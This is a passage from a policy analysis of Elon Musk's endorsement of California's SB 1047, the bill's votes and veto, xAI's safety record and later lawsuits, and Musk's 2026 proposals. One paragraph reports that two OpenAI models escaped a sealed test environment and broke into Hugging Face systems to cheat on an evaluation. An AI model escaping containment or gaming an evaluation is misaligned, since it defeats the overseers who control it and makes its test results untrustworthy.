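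These are the groups' own statements, and at least one group avoided handing over everything OpenAI had asked for. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, complained to reporters that its critics kept dodging questions about who paid them, according to The Decoder. Jason Kwon, who had signed OpenAI's letter against SB 1047, defended the subpoena to Encode by saying that Encode had filed a brief in Musk's case opposing the restructuring. That would justify asking whether Musk paid for the brief, but it is a weak reason for demanding the group's correspondence about a state transparency law. The court grew doubtful about how much OpenAI was asking for. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's mission alignment team, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great."

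One link between Musk and the bill's supporters, his 2015 gift to the Future of Life Institute, was always public. He gave the money eleven months before OpenAI existed, so he cannot have done it to hurt OpenAI.

### Mixed motives

Musk probably had more than one reason for the endorsement. A fairly relaxed conviction explains its content, and concern for his reputation explains its tone. Hendrycks may have prompted him to speak. Hostility to OpenAI probably made the decision easier, since Musk was already suing the company, but it explains little that the other reasons don't. A calculated attempt to burden competitors is the least likely reason, because xAI stood to bear at least as much of the burden as OpenAI.

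Musk's post alone cannot show how much each reason mattered, because in August 2024 they were all reasons to support the bill. Private messages could help, especially any between Musk and Hendrycks in the five days after OpenAI's letter. So could a memo from xAI's lawyers about what the bill would require, because a company that expects to gain from a rule usually works out how much. If Musk never asked what compliance would cost xAI, he was not calculating the company's gain, though he may not have been taking the bill very seriously either.

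Musk's choices about other laws are easier to observe than his motives. Backing a sound bill that OpenAI also backed, or that cost xAI more than anyone else, would suggest that he sincerely supports regulation, because a competitor looking for an advantage would lose interest in either case.

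## Did the endorsement affect the votes or the veto?

Musk's post came two days before the Assembly voted on SB 1047, three days before the Senate did and 34 days before Newsom's veto. It probably changed none of these decisions. The bill had more votes than it needed in the legislature, and Newsom, whom its supporters most needed to persuade, had little reason to want Musk's advice.

### The Assembly vote

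The official Assembly vote was 48 to 16, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), but Ghaffary (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’*, reported 41 to 9 that evening, and Astral Codex Ten gives 49 to 15.

The 41–9 count is an early one. The Assembly lets members add their votes after a roll call closes, and seven members added a yes on SB 1047 and seven added a no. The 49–15 count has the same total as the official one, 64 votes, so it probably counts one no vote as a yes.

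A bill needs 41 votes to pass the Assembly, a majority of all 80 seats, so not voting hurts a bill as much as voting no. The presiding officer can close the roll once a bill has enough votes, so SB 1047's 41 votes when its roll closed don't necessarily mean it only just had enough support. An uncontroversial bill about state hospitals had 42 votes when its roll closed that morning and ended the day at 74 to 2.

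Two of the seven late yes votes on SB 1047 came from privacy committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and appropriations committee chair Buffy Wicks. Both committees had approved the bill before Musk said anything about it.

The Journal lists names without parties. Sorted by party, the members voted as follows (one seat was vacant):

| | Yes | No | Present, did not vote | Absent through illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
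| Democrats | 46 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Republicans | 2 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 48 | 16 | 13 | 2 |

For Musk's post to have decided the result, at least eight of the 48 members who voted yes would have had to do so only because of it. The most likely candidates are the two Republicans, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron, but the bill would still have passed with 46 votes without them. The other six would have to be Democrats who had doubts about the bill and set them aside because of an endorsement from Musk, a Trump supporter.

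The Republican votes also don't suggest that Musk changed many minds. On the same day, the Assembly voted on AB 3048, a bill to make web browsers offer users a simple way to refuse the sale of their data. It got two Republican votes, the same number as SB 1047, without Musk's help. Six Republicans, including their leader, James Gallagher, did not vote on SB 1047, compared with three on the privacy bill. Perhaps Musk's post made a no vote awkward for a few of them, but abstaining did not help the bill.

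The Democrats' votes are more unusual. Of the 60 Democrats present, 14 opposed SB 1047 or did not vote, compared with three on the privacy bill. Pelosi, several other Democrats in Congress and San Francisco's mayor had all come out against SB 1047 by then, and their objections would have mattered more to Democrats in Sacramento than Musk's support. The Journal doesn't show why members voted as they did, but the opposition campaign seems to have had more effect than the endorsement.

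No legislator is known to have cited Musk's post as a reason for a vote. The Assembly's privacy committee had already passed the bill 8 to 0 in June, and its judiciary committee had passed it 9 to 1 in July, according to LegiScan's *Votes*.

Marc Berman, a Democrat whose district included Palo Alto, where most of xAI's team worked, voted yes. Musk may not have influenced him despite that connection, since the two seem to have disagreed about regulating deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or audio). On the day of the vote, the Assembly also gave final approval to Berman's AB 2655, a bill against deceptive political deepfakes, and within three weeks Musk was attacking California's new deepfake laws.

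### The Senate and the missing override

The Senate had passed an earlier version of the bill by 32 to 1 in May. The Assembly then amended it, so senators voted again on 29 August and approved it by either 30 to 9 or 29 to 9. LegiScan's *Comments* shows the lower figure. A vote added late may explain the difference, as it does for the Assembly vote. The bill received eight or nine votes more than the 21 it needed.

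The bill had lost two or three supporters since May and gained eight opponents, even though the August amendments had made it easier for companies to accept. There is no evidence that Musk's post kept more senators from withdrawing their support, although it could have swayed a few. The bill could have lost another eight supporters and still passed.

Overriding a veto is harder because it takes two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. The Senate had enough votes on either count, but the Assembly was six short.

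Nine Democrats had been ill or had not voted, and the Assembly could have overridden Newsom if six of them had joined the original 48. But 46 of the 48 belonged to the governor's party, and voting for a bill is much easier than publicly defeating the governor who rejected it. California's legislature regularly passes bills by more than two-thirds, but it had not overridden a veto for more than forty years. The deadline for an override passed on 30 November without a vote.

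Musk's support would have been most useful for overriding the veto, since Republicans had less reason than Democrats to protect Newsom. The Assembly would have had the 54 votes it needed if every original supporter had voted for the override and Musk had persuaded six more Republicans, but he does not appear to have tried.

### What the polls can show

If Musk affected public opinion, legislators and the governor might also have noticed. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, polled Californians about the bill three times that summer. On 9 July, 59 percent supported it and 20 percent opposed it. Support was 65 percent and opposition 25 percent on 4 and 5 August, and 70 percent and 13 percent on 25 and 26 August.

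The last poll is of limited use for measuring the endorsement's effect because Musk posted at about 4 p.m. on its second and final day, when most respondents had probably already answered. Support had also been rising before he posted, though some of the rise may be chance, since the margins of error were four or five points.

The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, published a poll that found the opposite, with 28 percent in favour and 46 percent against. In their question, the pollsters told people that the bill would set up a new state agency to decide how companies could develop AI, and that small startups could face fines of tens of millions of dollars for disobeying state bureaucrats. They added that companies might leave California and take jobs with them. The August amendments had removed the planned agency from the bill, and the bill's cost thresholds would have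 spared small startups.

The institute's wording was fairer, but it also favored the bill. It described a law that would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions. It mentioned no drawbacks, and few people will oppose such a law without hearing any.

Polls about the same bill differed by more than thirty points, which means that most respondents were reacting to the description they were given. They had probably heard little about SB 1047 beforehand. The most trustworthy result is therefore from the poll whose wording both sides had agreed on. Respondents in that poll favored the bill 62 to 25, close to the institute's own results, so support was broad without Musk.

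A YouGov poll in September, after his post, found that nearly 80 percent of voters nationally supported the bill (Brice, 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). It can't be compared with the August figures because it covered the whole country and asked a different question. The Economic Security Project, a national group allied with one of the bill's sponsors, commissioned the poll.

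None of these polls measured whether Musk changed anyone's mind. Even a large effect might not have mattered, since Newsom vetoed a bill that a clear majority of Californians had already told pollsters they wanted. Support that depends on how a pollster describes a bill is seldom strong enough to lose a governor votes later.

### Newsom's reasons

Newsom had sounded doubtful for months. In May, at an AI conference in San Francisco, he warned that over-regulating the technology could put California in a "perilous position". On 17 September, three weeks after Musk's post, he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that he was worried about the bill's "chilling effect", particularly on open-source developers. He wanted to separate demonstrable risks from hypothetical ones, and said, "I can't solve for everything."

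Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, the day before his deadline. His main criticisms, in his message to the Senate, were that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and ignored how people used them. He thought the focus on large models could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He wanted rules that considered whether an AI system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and he complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

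Newsom's first criticism, that the bill spared small models, annoyed its supporters more than the veto did. Astral Codex Ten wrote that nobody had opposed the bill for that reason. Opponents had spent the summer demanding guarantees that the bill would not cover smaller developers, and Wiener had gladly given them. Newsom rejected the bill for something its critics had asked for, and he did not propose a stricter one to replace it.

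Newsom had a point about small models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for most models but only 10^23, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological data such as DNA sequences. Federal officials evidently thought a small model could be dangerous if it was trained on enough biological data. That was a good argument for adding a second threshold to SB 1047 but a poor one for having no law, because the largest models would still be dangerous even if small ones were too.

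Newsom's veto message makes more sense if he meant that the state should regulate how AI is used, as several of the bill's scientific critics wanted. One of Astral Codex Ten's sources suggested this interpretation. In the blog's example, OpenAI trains a model and another company adapts it to do paralegal work for a law firm. Under this approach, the second company should carry most of the responsibility for the model's safety. Brice reports that Newsom asked for a future bill limited to AI in high-risk settings, which supports this reading.

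But SB 1047 was mainly about people who would ignore such rules. The blog asked whether California would regulate al-Qaeda if the group adapted a model released by Meta to make a weapon. A rule about uses works on hospitals, banks and employers, which have licences and lawyers and can be sued. It does little to stop a terrorist, so in that case the developer is the only party a state can usefully regulate.

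Newsom's other complaint, that the bill applied strict standards to even basic functions, was weaker. The bill's duties applied to the model as a whole and concerned only critical harms, so a developer would not have needed an audit each time its chatbot did a routine task.

In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Musk had told the governors the same thing in 2017. Newsom also rejected OpenAI's central argument. He disagreed with people who thought California had no role in matters that touched national security, and he allowed that a California-only approach might be justified if Congress did nothing.

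Newsom therefore accepted the general case for regulating AI early, which was all Musk's post had offered. They differed over whether this bill was well designed, and Musk had written nothing about its design. A supporter hoping to change Newsom's mind needed to explain why a model's size was a sensible test. Amodei's letter discussed the bill's design in detail, but it didn't persuade Newsom either.

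### Who lobbied the governor

Ghaffary reported that OpenAI, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz all had registered lobbyists working on the bill. Together with the public appeals from OpenAI and Pelosi, this shows that Newsom heard from the bill's opponents, but not who influenced his decision.

The evidence about private lobbying is thinner. Astral Codex Ten says that Ron Conway, a startup investor who is one of Newsom's closest allies and biggest donors, "apparently" lobbied against SB 1047, and that he is plausibly at the top of the list of people Newsom owes favours. When Newsom faced a recall vote in 2021, Conway helped to organise the technology industry behind him and gave $200,000 of his own money.

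The blog acknowledges that its account comes from anonymous people on the losing side. Its author couldn't explain why Conway cared so much about the bill, since Conway had no more money in AI than many other investors. The donation and the friendship are real, but both predate SB 1047 by years and would fit any decision that pleased Silicon Valley. The blog suggests that something "vaguely similar" applied to Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and to Garry Tan of Y Combinator, and refers readers to Politico for more. These are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but they don't establish that any of these men changed Newsom's mind, and his remarks in May suggest that he needed little persuading.

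Fei-Fei Li's influence is easier to trace. Li, a Stanford researcher, had argued in *Fortune* that the bill would harm American innovation, and both Pelosi and the members of Congress who wrote letters opposing the bill cited her article. On the day of the veto, Newsom named Li first among the experts who would advise him on a replacement, work that later contributed to SB 53. Li also ran World Labs, a startup that had raised $230 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz. Critics objected that neither *Fortune* nor the congressional letters had mentioned the connection.

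Readers of her article should have been told about it. But Li was also a leading researcher with sincere doubts about the bill, and Newsom could have chosen her for that reason alone. Some of her doubts concerned the shutdown requirement and open-source models, a problem the final text had already addressed in large part.

The bill's supporters lobbied too, and some of them had far better access to Newsom, a Democrat, than Musk did. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women wrote to him. In the last week, more than a hundred Hollywood figures, including the producer Shonda Rhimes and the actor Mark Hamill, asked him to sign. Hollywood is one of California's most important industries and a large source of Democratic money. Since its stars failed to persuade Newsom, a few posts by a Trump supporter probably couldn't have either.

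Newsom also had other ways to satisfy people who wanted him to act on AI. Brice notes that Newsom had signed 17 AI bills in the weeks before the veto, on subjects from election deepfakes to watermarks that identify AI-made content. Astral Codex Ten regards these bills as cover for the veto. They may also reflect a real preference for laws against harms people had already seen, since he had talked about demonstrable risks before he decided.

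### Musk's standing with Newsom and Wiener

Musk was in a poor position to influence Newsom. When Musk said in July that he was moving SpaceX and X to Texas, he blamed a schools law Newsom had signed. Newsom replied on X, "You bent the knee", above a screenshot of an old post in which Donald Trump boasted that he could have made Musk beg.

They fell out again later that month, this time over AI. Musk shared a video that used an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice to mock her presidential campaign. Newsom wrote that manipulating a voice this way should be illegal and that he would soon sign a bill to ban it. Musk replied that parody was legal in America, citing a professor with a crude joke name.

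On 17 September, the day he spoke with Benioff, Newsom signed three bills on political deepfakes, including Berman's. Musk accused Newsom of violating the Constitution by making a parody video illegal, and posted the video again. On 2 October a federal judge blocked most of one of the three laws on free-speech grounds, so Musk's complaint had some legal merit.

In the five weeks between Musk's endorsement and the veto, his main message to Newsom about AI regulation was that California had just passed an unconstitutional law on it. This was compatible with his endorsement, since a person can want safety tests for powerful models and still think that a state should not police satire. But people who want a governor's support do not usually spend the month before his decision attacking him publicly, as Musk did in front of nearly 200 million followers.

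Newsom's hostility to Musk isn't needed to explain the veto. His veto message did not mention Musk, and his objections to the bill were similar to those he had hinted at before Musk endorsed it. Their quarrel could have influenced him in either direction. Newsom was campaigning for Harris and Musk for Trump, so Newsom had political reasons not to be seen taking Musk's side five weeks before the presidential election. But signing the bill would also have put Musk's own company under the supervision of California's attorney general, a Democrat, which might have appealed to a governor who wanted to annoy Musk.

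Musk's relations with Wiener were no better, and the endorsement did not improve them. Grimes (2024), in *Elon Musk on California’s Flagrant Sen. Scott Wiener*, reported on 30 September, the day after the veto, that Musk had called the senator "an utter scumbag". The exchange was not about AI. Musk was responding to a post about Wiener's legislation and his appearance at the Folsom Street Fair, a San Francisco festival for leather and fetish enthusiasts.

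The insult probably came too late to affect the veto, which Newsom had announced that Sunday afternoon. It suggests that Musk had never been working with Wiener, the bill's author. A businessman who had spent a month trying to get a law passed would normally have commented when the governor vetoed it, but Musk's best-reported comment on Wiener that weekend was about a street fair.

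## What Musk and xAI did about AI regulation after the veto

Donald Trump won the presidential election five weeks after the veto. Musk had spent more than $250 million to help him win, and then went to work for the new administration. He could now ask the president for an AI regulator if he wanted one.

### In the Trump administration

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. The order had used the same computing threshold as SB 1047 and required the largest developers to report their safety tests to the federal government. Trump did not replace the reporting requirement. Musk, who took charge of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump created to cut federal spending, does not appear to have objected publicly to the revocation.

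DOGE's cuts nearly reached the government's work on AI safety. In February, newspapers reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology planned to dismiss hundreds of recent hires, including some at the US AI Safety Institute, which tested new models for dangerous abilities. The institute survived, and in June the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Musk is not known to have had a part in singling it out, but he did not publicly defend it, although it was the closest thing in Washington to the public body with "insight" that he had wanted since 2017.

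At the end of February 2025, while he was running DOGE, Musk told Joe Rogan that the chance of annihilation was about 20 percent, the top of the range he had given a year earlier, but he did not follow this with a proposal. Vice President JD Vance had just told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", and Musk did not object to the administration taking that view.

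Musk left the government at the end of May and within days fell out with Trump over the budget bill. The House version would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, which would have blocked any successor to SB 1047. Musk called the bill a "disgusting abomination", but his complaint was about the national debt. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the AI clause on 1 July, with no visible help from him.

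Semafor had hoped, and Adam Thierer had feared, that Musk would persuade Republicans to regulate AI. That did not happen in 2025. Musk may have argued for regulation in private, as he says he did with Obama, but if so, he had no visible success.

### The expert report and SB 53

Newsom kept his promise to find a replacement for SB 1047. The working group he set up, led by Fei-Fei Li and two other scholars, published its final report in June 2025. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and the government makes them disclose enough for others to check those practices. Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January as a much smaller bill. On 9 July he rewrote it to follow the group's advice, as his press release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025) announced.

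The legislature passed SB 53 in September and Newsom signed it on the 29th, exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as SB 1047 would have, but places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a justification when they change it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and give employees an anonymous channel for raising concerns.

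SB 53 leaves out much of what made SB 1047 demanding. It does not require annual audits or a way to shut models down, and it does not forbid companies from releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, compared with roughly $46 million under SB 1047 for a first violation involving Grok-3. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, presents the law as a way of gathering evidence. It argues that acting too early may entrench bad rules while waiting may leave people exposed, so the sensible first step is to make companies disclose what they know. Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, advised on the study.

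Both explanations are probably right. The working group gave Newsom a principled reason to prefer disclosure, and companies lobbied to keep the bill from going further.

Neither Musk nor xAI appears to have taken a public position on SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed three weeks before Newsom signed it. Endorsing it would have been easier for Musk than endorsing SB 1047, because it required less of his company and addressed the governor's objections, and he had already publicly supported a stricter bill. His silence suggests that the 2024 post did not begin a commitment to Californian AI law. It also fits the theory that he endorsed SB 1047 partly to embarrass OpenAI, which opposed SB 53 much less openly and so gave him less to contrast himself with. But it is weak evidence for that theory, since he may have been paying attention to other things.

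SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Outsiders can check whether xAI has published a framework, but they cannot check whether the company follows it or see the incident reports, which companies file confidentially. The attorney general does not appear to have brought a case against xAI under the law, which may mean that the company has complied or that the state has not yet looked closely.

### xAI's own safety record

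xAI's record before the law took effect better indicates how seriously it took the duties in SB 1047. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, xAI and other developers promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. xAI published a draft that month, but it applied only to future models that the company was not yet developing. It therefore did not cover Grok-3, which xAI released a week later and which SB 1047 would have covered.

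In its draft framework, xAI promised a revised version within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out in May 2025 that xAI had missed this deadline. xAI published the final framework on 20 August.

xAI's framework includes numerical thresholds, which many such frameworks lack, but some of them are undemanding. To guard against loss of control, xAI measures dishonesty with MASK, a test that Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety helped develop. MASK records what a model says is true without pressure, then checks whether the model contradicts itself under pressure. xAI's standard for releasing a model is a dishonesty rate below 50% on this test.

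xAI released Grok-4 on 9 July 2025, before the framework was final and without a safety report. The day before, the version of Grok that replied to users on X had praised Hitler. Colorado Newsline's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026) reported that Grok had also called itself "MechaHitler" and drawn attention to people's Jewish surnames. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for launching a frontier model without reporting on its testing. Hendrycks replied that the company had tested Grok-4 for dangerous capabilities, but xAI published no results until late August, when it released a model card, a short report on the model's tests.

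SB 1047 would not have covered the offensive posts, which were far from a critical harm, but the missing report was the sort of omission it addressed. Musk could have published a report without a law, and his competitors, including those that had opposed SB 1047, usually published theirs at or near release.

From late December 2025, X users asked Grok to edit photographs of women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or even less clothing. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised pictures in eleven days. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the service. Regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations, as did California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. xAI first limited the feature to paying subscribers, then blocked edits that put real people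 in revealing clothing. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made, and accused the British government of looking for an excuse to censor.

This too falls outside the bill's definition of critical harm, so it doesn't contradict the text Musk endorsed, but it does bear on his stated reason for endorsing it. He had written that he wanted AI regulated like any product that might put the public at risk, but when his own product hurt people, he treated much of the official response as an attack on speech.

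The Future of Life Institute had a panel of independent experts grade the leading AI developers on safety. xAI got a D in both July and December 2025. Anthropic got a C+ both times, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind also did better than xAI. The panel had to rely mainly on public documents and companies' survey answers, so the grades partly measure how open the companies were rather than how careful they were. Even so, the institute had no evident reason to mark xAI down, since Musk had given it $10 million in 2015.

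xAI has done some work on safety since. Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, reported improvements with the September release. By then Musk's rocket company owned xAI. SpaceX bought it in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI on 6 July, according to Constantin (2026), in *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump's AI order*. In October Musk said the unit would become SpaceXSI, because Trump had told federal agencies to write "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", but he gave no date. The X network belongs to the same unit, so its parent company is far above the revenue at which SB 53's main duties begin.

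### Two lawsuits against state laws

xAI sued over California's AB 2013 on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to publish a high-level summary of the datasets used to develop it. Both houses of the legislature passed it unanimously, and Newsom signed it the same weekend he vetoed SB 1047.

IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) lists xAI's constitutional claims. xAI argued that the First Amendment bars California from forcing a company to speak. The Fifth Amendment requires the state to pay for private property it takes, and xAI argued that its choice of training data was a trade secret that publication would destroy. It also brought a Fourteenth Amendment claim.

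On 5 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He agreed that xAI had a right to sue, since California had not ruled out enforcing the law against it, but found its property claim too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). The company had to show that the specific information it would have to disclose was secret, and valuable because it was secret. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quoted Bernal as saying that xAI relied instead on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. The law firm Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) cautioned that Bernal had not declared the law constitutional. He had held only that xAI did not meet the high standard for emergency relief.

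xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit and filed its opening brief on 15 May, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026). On 22 July the Knight Institute, in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argued on California's side that developers hold a monopoly on information about systems the public uses every day. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology filed another brief for the state the same day, *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), together with 28 scholars and civil society groups. This was one of the groups whose papers OpenAI had demanded while looking for Musk's hidden hand in the campaign against it. A year later it was opposing his company in court, which is hard to reconcile with the suspicion that he controlled it.

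The second suit challenges Colorado's AI Act. The 2024 law requires developers to take reasonable care that AI used in important decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan, does not discriminate unlawfully. xAI sued on 9 April 2026. It objected that the state wanted developers to "embed the state's preferred views" in their systems, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law*.

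xAI's central legal claim is that developing an AI model is an "expressive act". If it is, then a law that makes xAI change its training data or its instructions to Grok alters the company's speech. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026) explains that a court would then apply "strict scrutiny", under which Colorado must show a compelling interest and prove that it chose the least restrictive way to serve it. Few laws survive that test. xAI also argued that some of the law's key terms were unconstitutional and, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026), that the Act violated the Commerce Clause.

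Two weeks later the Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side, with its own complaint that the Act denied people equal protection. On 27 April Judge Cyrus Chung barred Colorado from punishing violations that occur before, or within 14 days after, a decision on xAI's request to suspend the Act (NTD, *Judge Blocks Enforcement of Colorado's New AI Law*, 2026). The order, issued before the Act's start date of 30 June, gave xAI more time but settled none of the constitutional questions.

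A person can support SB 1047 and oppose both of these laws without contradiction, because SB 1047 dealt with critical harms, while AB 2013 concerns training data and Colorado's Act concerns fairness in everyday decisions. xAI had made a similar distinction in Europe. In July 2025 it signed the safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, but not the chapters on transparency and copyright, and said that other parts of the EU's rules would greatly harm innovation. The safety chapter asks developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce severe risks, so xAI's signature is the best evidence after 2024 that Musk would act on his support for such rules. The signature added little burden, though, because the EU's AI Act already imposed such duties and signing made it easier to show compliance.

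| Measure | What it asks of developers | Response from Musk or xAI |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Prevent critical harms from the largest models, with audits | Musk endorsed it |
| EU code, safety chapter (2025) | Assess and reduce severe risks from the most powerful models | xAI signed |
| SB 53 (in force 2026) | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | No known position |
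| AB 2013 (in force 2026) | Publish a summary of training data | xAI sued in December 2025 |
| Colorado AI Act (2024) | Take reasonable care to avoid discrimination in important decisions | xAI sued in April 2026 |

xAI's legal arguments reach further than its targets, though. Andreessen Horowitz had used the Commerce Clause against SB 1047, and a ruling that building a model is protected speech would give every developer a new weapon against safety laws as well. Colorado's lawyers could never claim that preventing unfair loan decisions is as urgent as preventing a bioweapon, so SB 1047 might have survived strict scrutiny where their Act did not. But a company that wanted frontier models regulated like aircraft would have been wiser to attack Colorado's definitions and leave out the claim that models are speech. SB 53 is still more exposed, because it consists largely of duties to publish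 things, and xAI's case against AB 2013 is that a state cannot compel such publication.

### Federal pre-emption

The Colorado case also made xAI an ally in the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered an AI Litigation Task Force to be created, and in March 2026 his administration published a legislative framework for a national policy. Barnes & Thornburg, in *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026), judged the Justice Department's intervention consistent with both. Because a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, the administration needed either an act of Congress or a court ruling, and xAI's suit gave it a chance at a ruling.

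Musk does not appear to have said whether Congress should override state laws on frontier AI. xAI's Commerce Clause claim and its allies in court point towards a single national market with few state rules. But opponents of regulation are not the only ones who object to a patchwork of state laws. Jenner & Block noted that Colorado's governor and attorney general had also complained of a "state-by-state patchwork". OpenAI made the same argument against SB 1047 in August 2024, and Musk endorsed the bill anyway.

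### Musk's proposals in 2026

In a July 2026 interview with *The Economist*, Musk proposed that frontier AI companies give their competitors a week or two of early access to each new model, and that their leaders talk every few weeks about safety and security. Government would act only if a company flagged a problem in a rival's model and the rival refused to deal with it. He wanted this to start "immediately" because he thought six months was a long time at the current pace (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*).

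Musk had wanted a review before release since at least 2017, and in some ways the July plan is stricter than SB 1047, which did not give anyone outside the company access to an unreleased model. But his view of who should do the reviewing had changed. He had once asked the governors whether they would trust aircraft makers without the FAA. Now he said that an official without deep technical knowledge would find it "quite difficult" to judge whether a model should be released. Aviation regulators dealt with this problem by hiring engineers, and Musk did not explain why that would not work for AI.

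Rivals would be knowledgeable reviewers, but they would also gain from delaying each other, and a company that was behind would learn a lot from two weeks with the leader's model. Musk's company was not a member of the Frontier Model Forum, where Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and others already share information about threats, though not unreleased models. By mid-September the other companies had turned the idea down, according to the headline of a German news report, *Elon Musk schlägt vor, dass sich KI-Firmen gegenseitig kontrollieren* (2026).

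On 21 July, the day after the interview, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. SB 1047's definition of critical harm had included serious crimes by models acting largely on their own, but the damage here was far below the bill's threshold. Musk commented "We are in the Singularity" on a post that listed the breach among other recent advances, referring to the supposed point at which technological change becomes too fast for people to follow. He did not call for a law in response.

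Six weeks later, Musk criticised regulation at a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina. According to a forum user's summary of the video, SmokingJoe's *Elon Musk Warns Against AI Regulation, Predicts 1 Billion Humanoid Robots* (2026), he argued that new technologies should be "default legal" and that heavy rules, especially in the EU, slow innovation and favour established companies over startups. The Norwegian article *Musk kritiserer Europas KI-reguleringer* (Knudsen, 2026) also reports his view that Europe's rules badly delay development, and mentions his earlier warnings about AI.

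Startup investors had said the same about SB 1047 in 2024, and Musk ignored them. "Default legal" does not strictly conflict with the bill, which let companies build and release models without asking permission. But his emphasis had shifted far from regulating "any product/technology that is a potential risk to the public".

On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that developers must increase AI's abilities more slowly so that safety work could catch up. He wanted outside evaluators inside each leading company with the same access as employees, cooperation among companies in democratic countries, and eventually an agreement that included China. An hour later Musk quoted the essay on X and added, "Dario is right." Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that this shocked people who follow AI because Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide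 calls for a slowdown. That overlooks the 2023 pause letter, which he signed, but it is fair to his later conduct, since he did not sign the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement against building superintelligence, as Hinton and Bengio did.

Musk's three-word post, like his endorsement of SB 1047, was short, favourable and free of detail. Sam Altman, by contrast, committed OpenAI to admitting evaluators of the kind Amodei described. On 14 September Trump called the whole idea a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. In *Dario Is Right* (2026), published three days later, the commentator Aldo Grech observed that neither Altman nor Musk had since defended the position, and that Musk had given up nothing by posting.

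That judgement is a little harsh, because investors do not like agreeing with a competitor about slowing down. But Musk could have turned a post into a commitment and did not.

### OpenAI and Musk trade places

In August 2024, when Musk broke with OpenAI over SB 1047, OpenAI told Wiener that frontier AI was a matter for the federal government. In August 2026, it asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards". At the time, xAI was in court against California's law on training data.

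The two laws are different, and OpenAI's motives deserve the same suspicion as Musk's. OpenAI made its request a month after its own models had attacked Hugging Face, when it had good reason to want to look responsible, and a large company can bear new duties more easily than a small one. Even so, Musk could have shown that he cared more about the rule than the rivalry by supporting a stronger SB 53 alongside OpenAI, and he does not appear to have done so.

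Musk preferred a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September he was one of six technology leaders who signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at a lunch with Trump. The accord calls for companies to set up internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. SB 1047 would also have required outside audits, but the attorney general could have sued to enforce them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Officials from Trump's AI task force have since met the companies, including SpaceX, and set a deadline for an external auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

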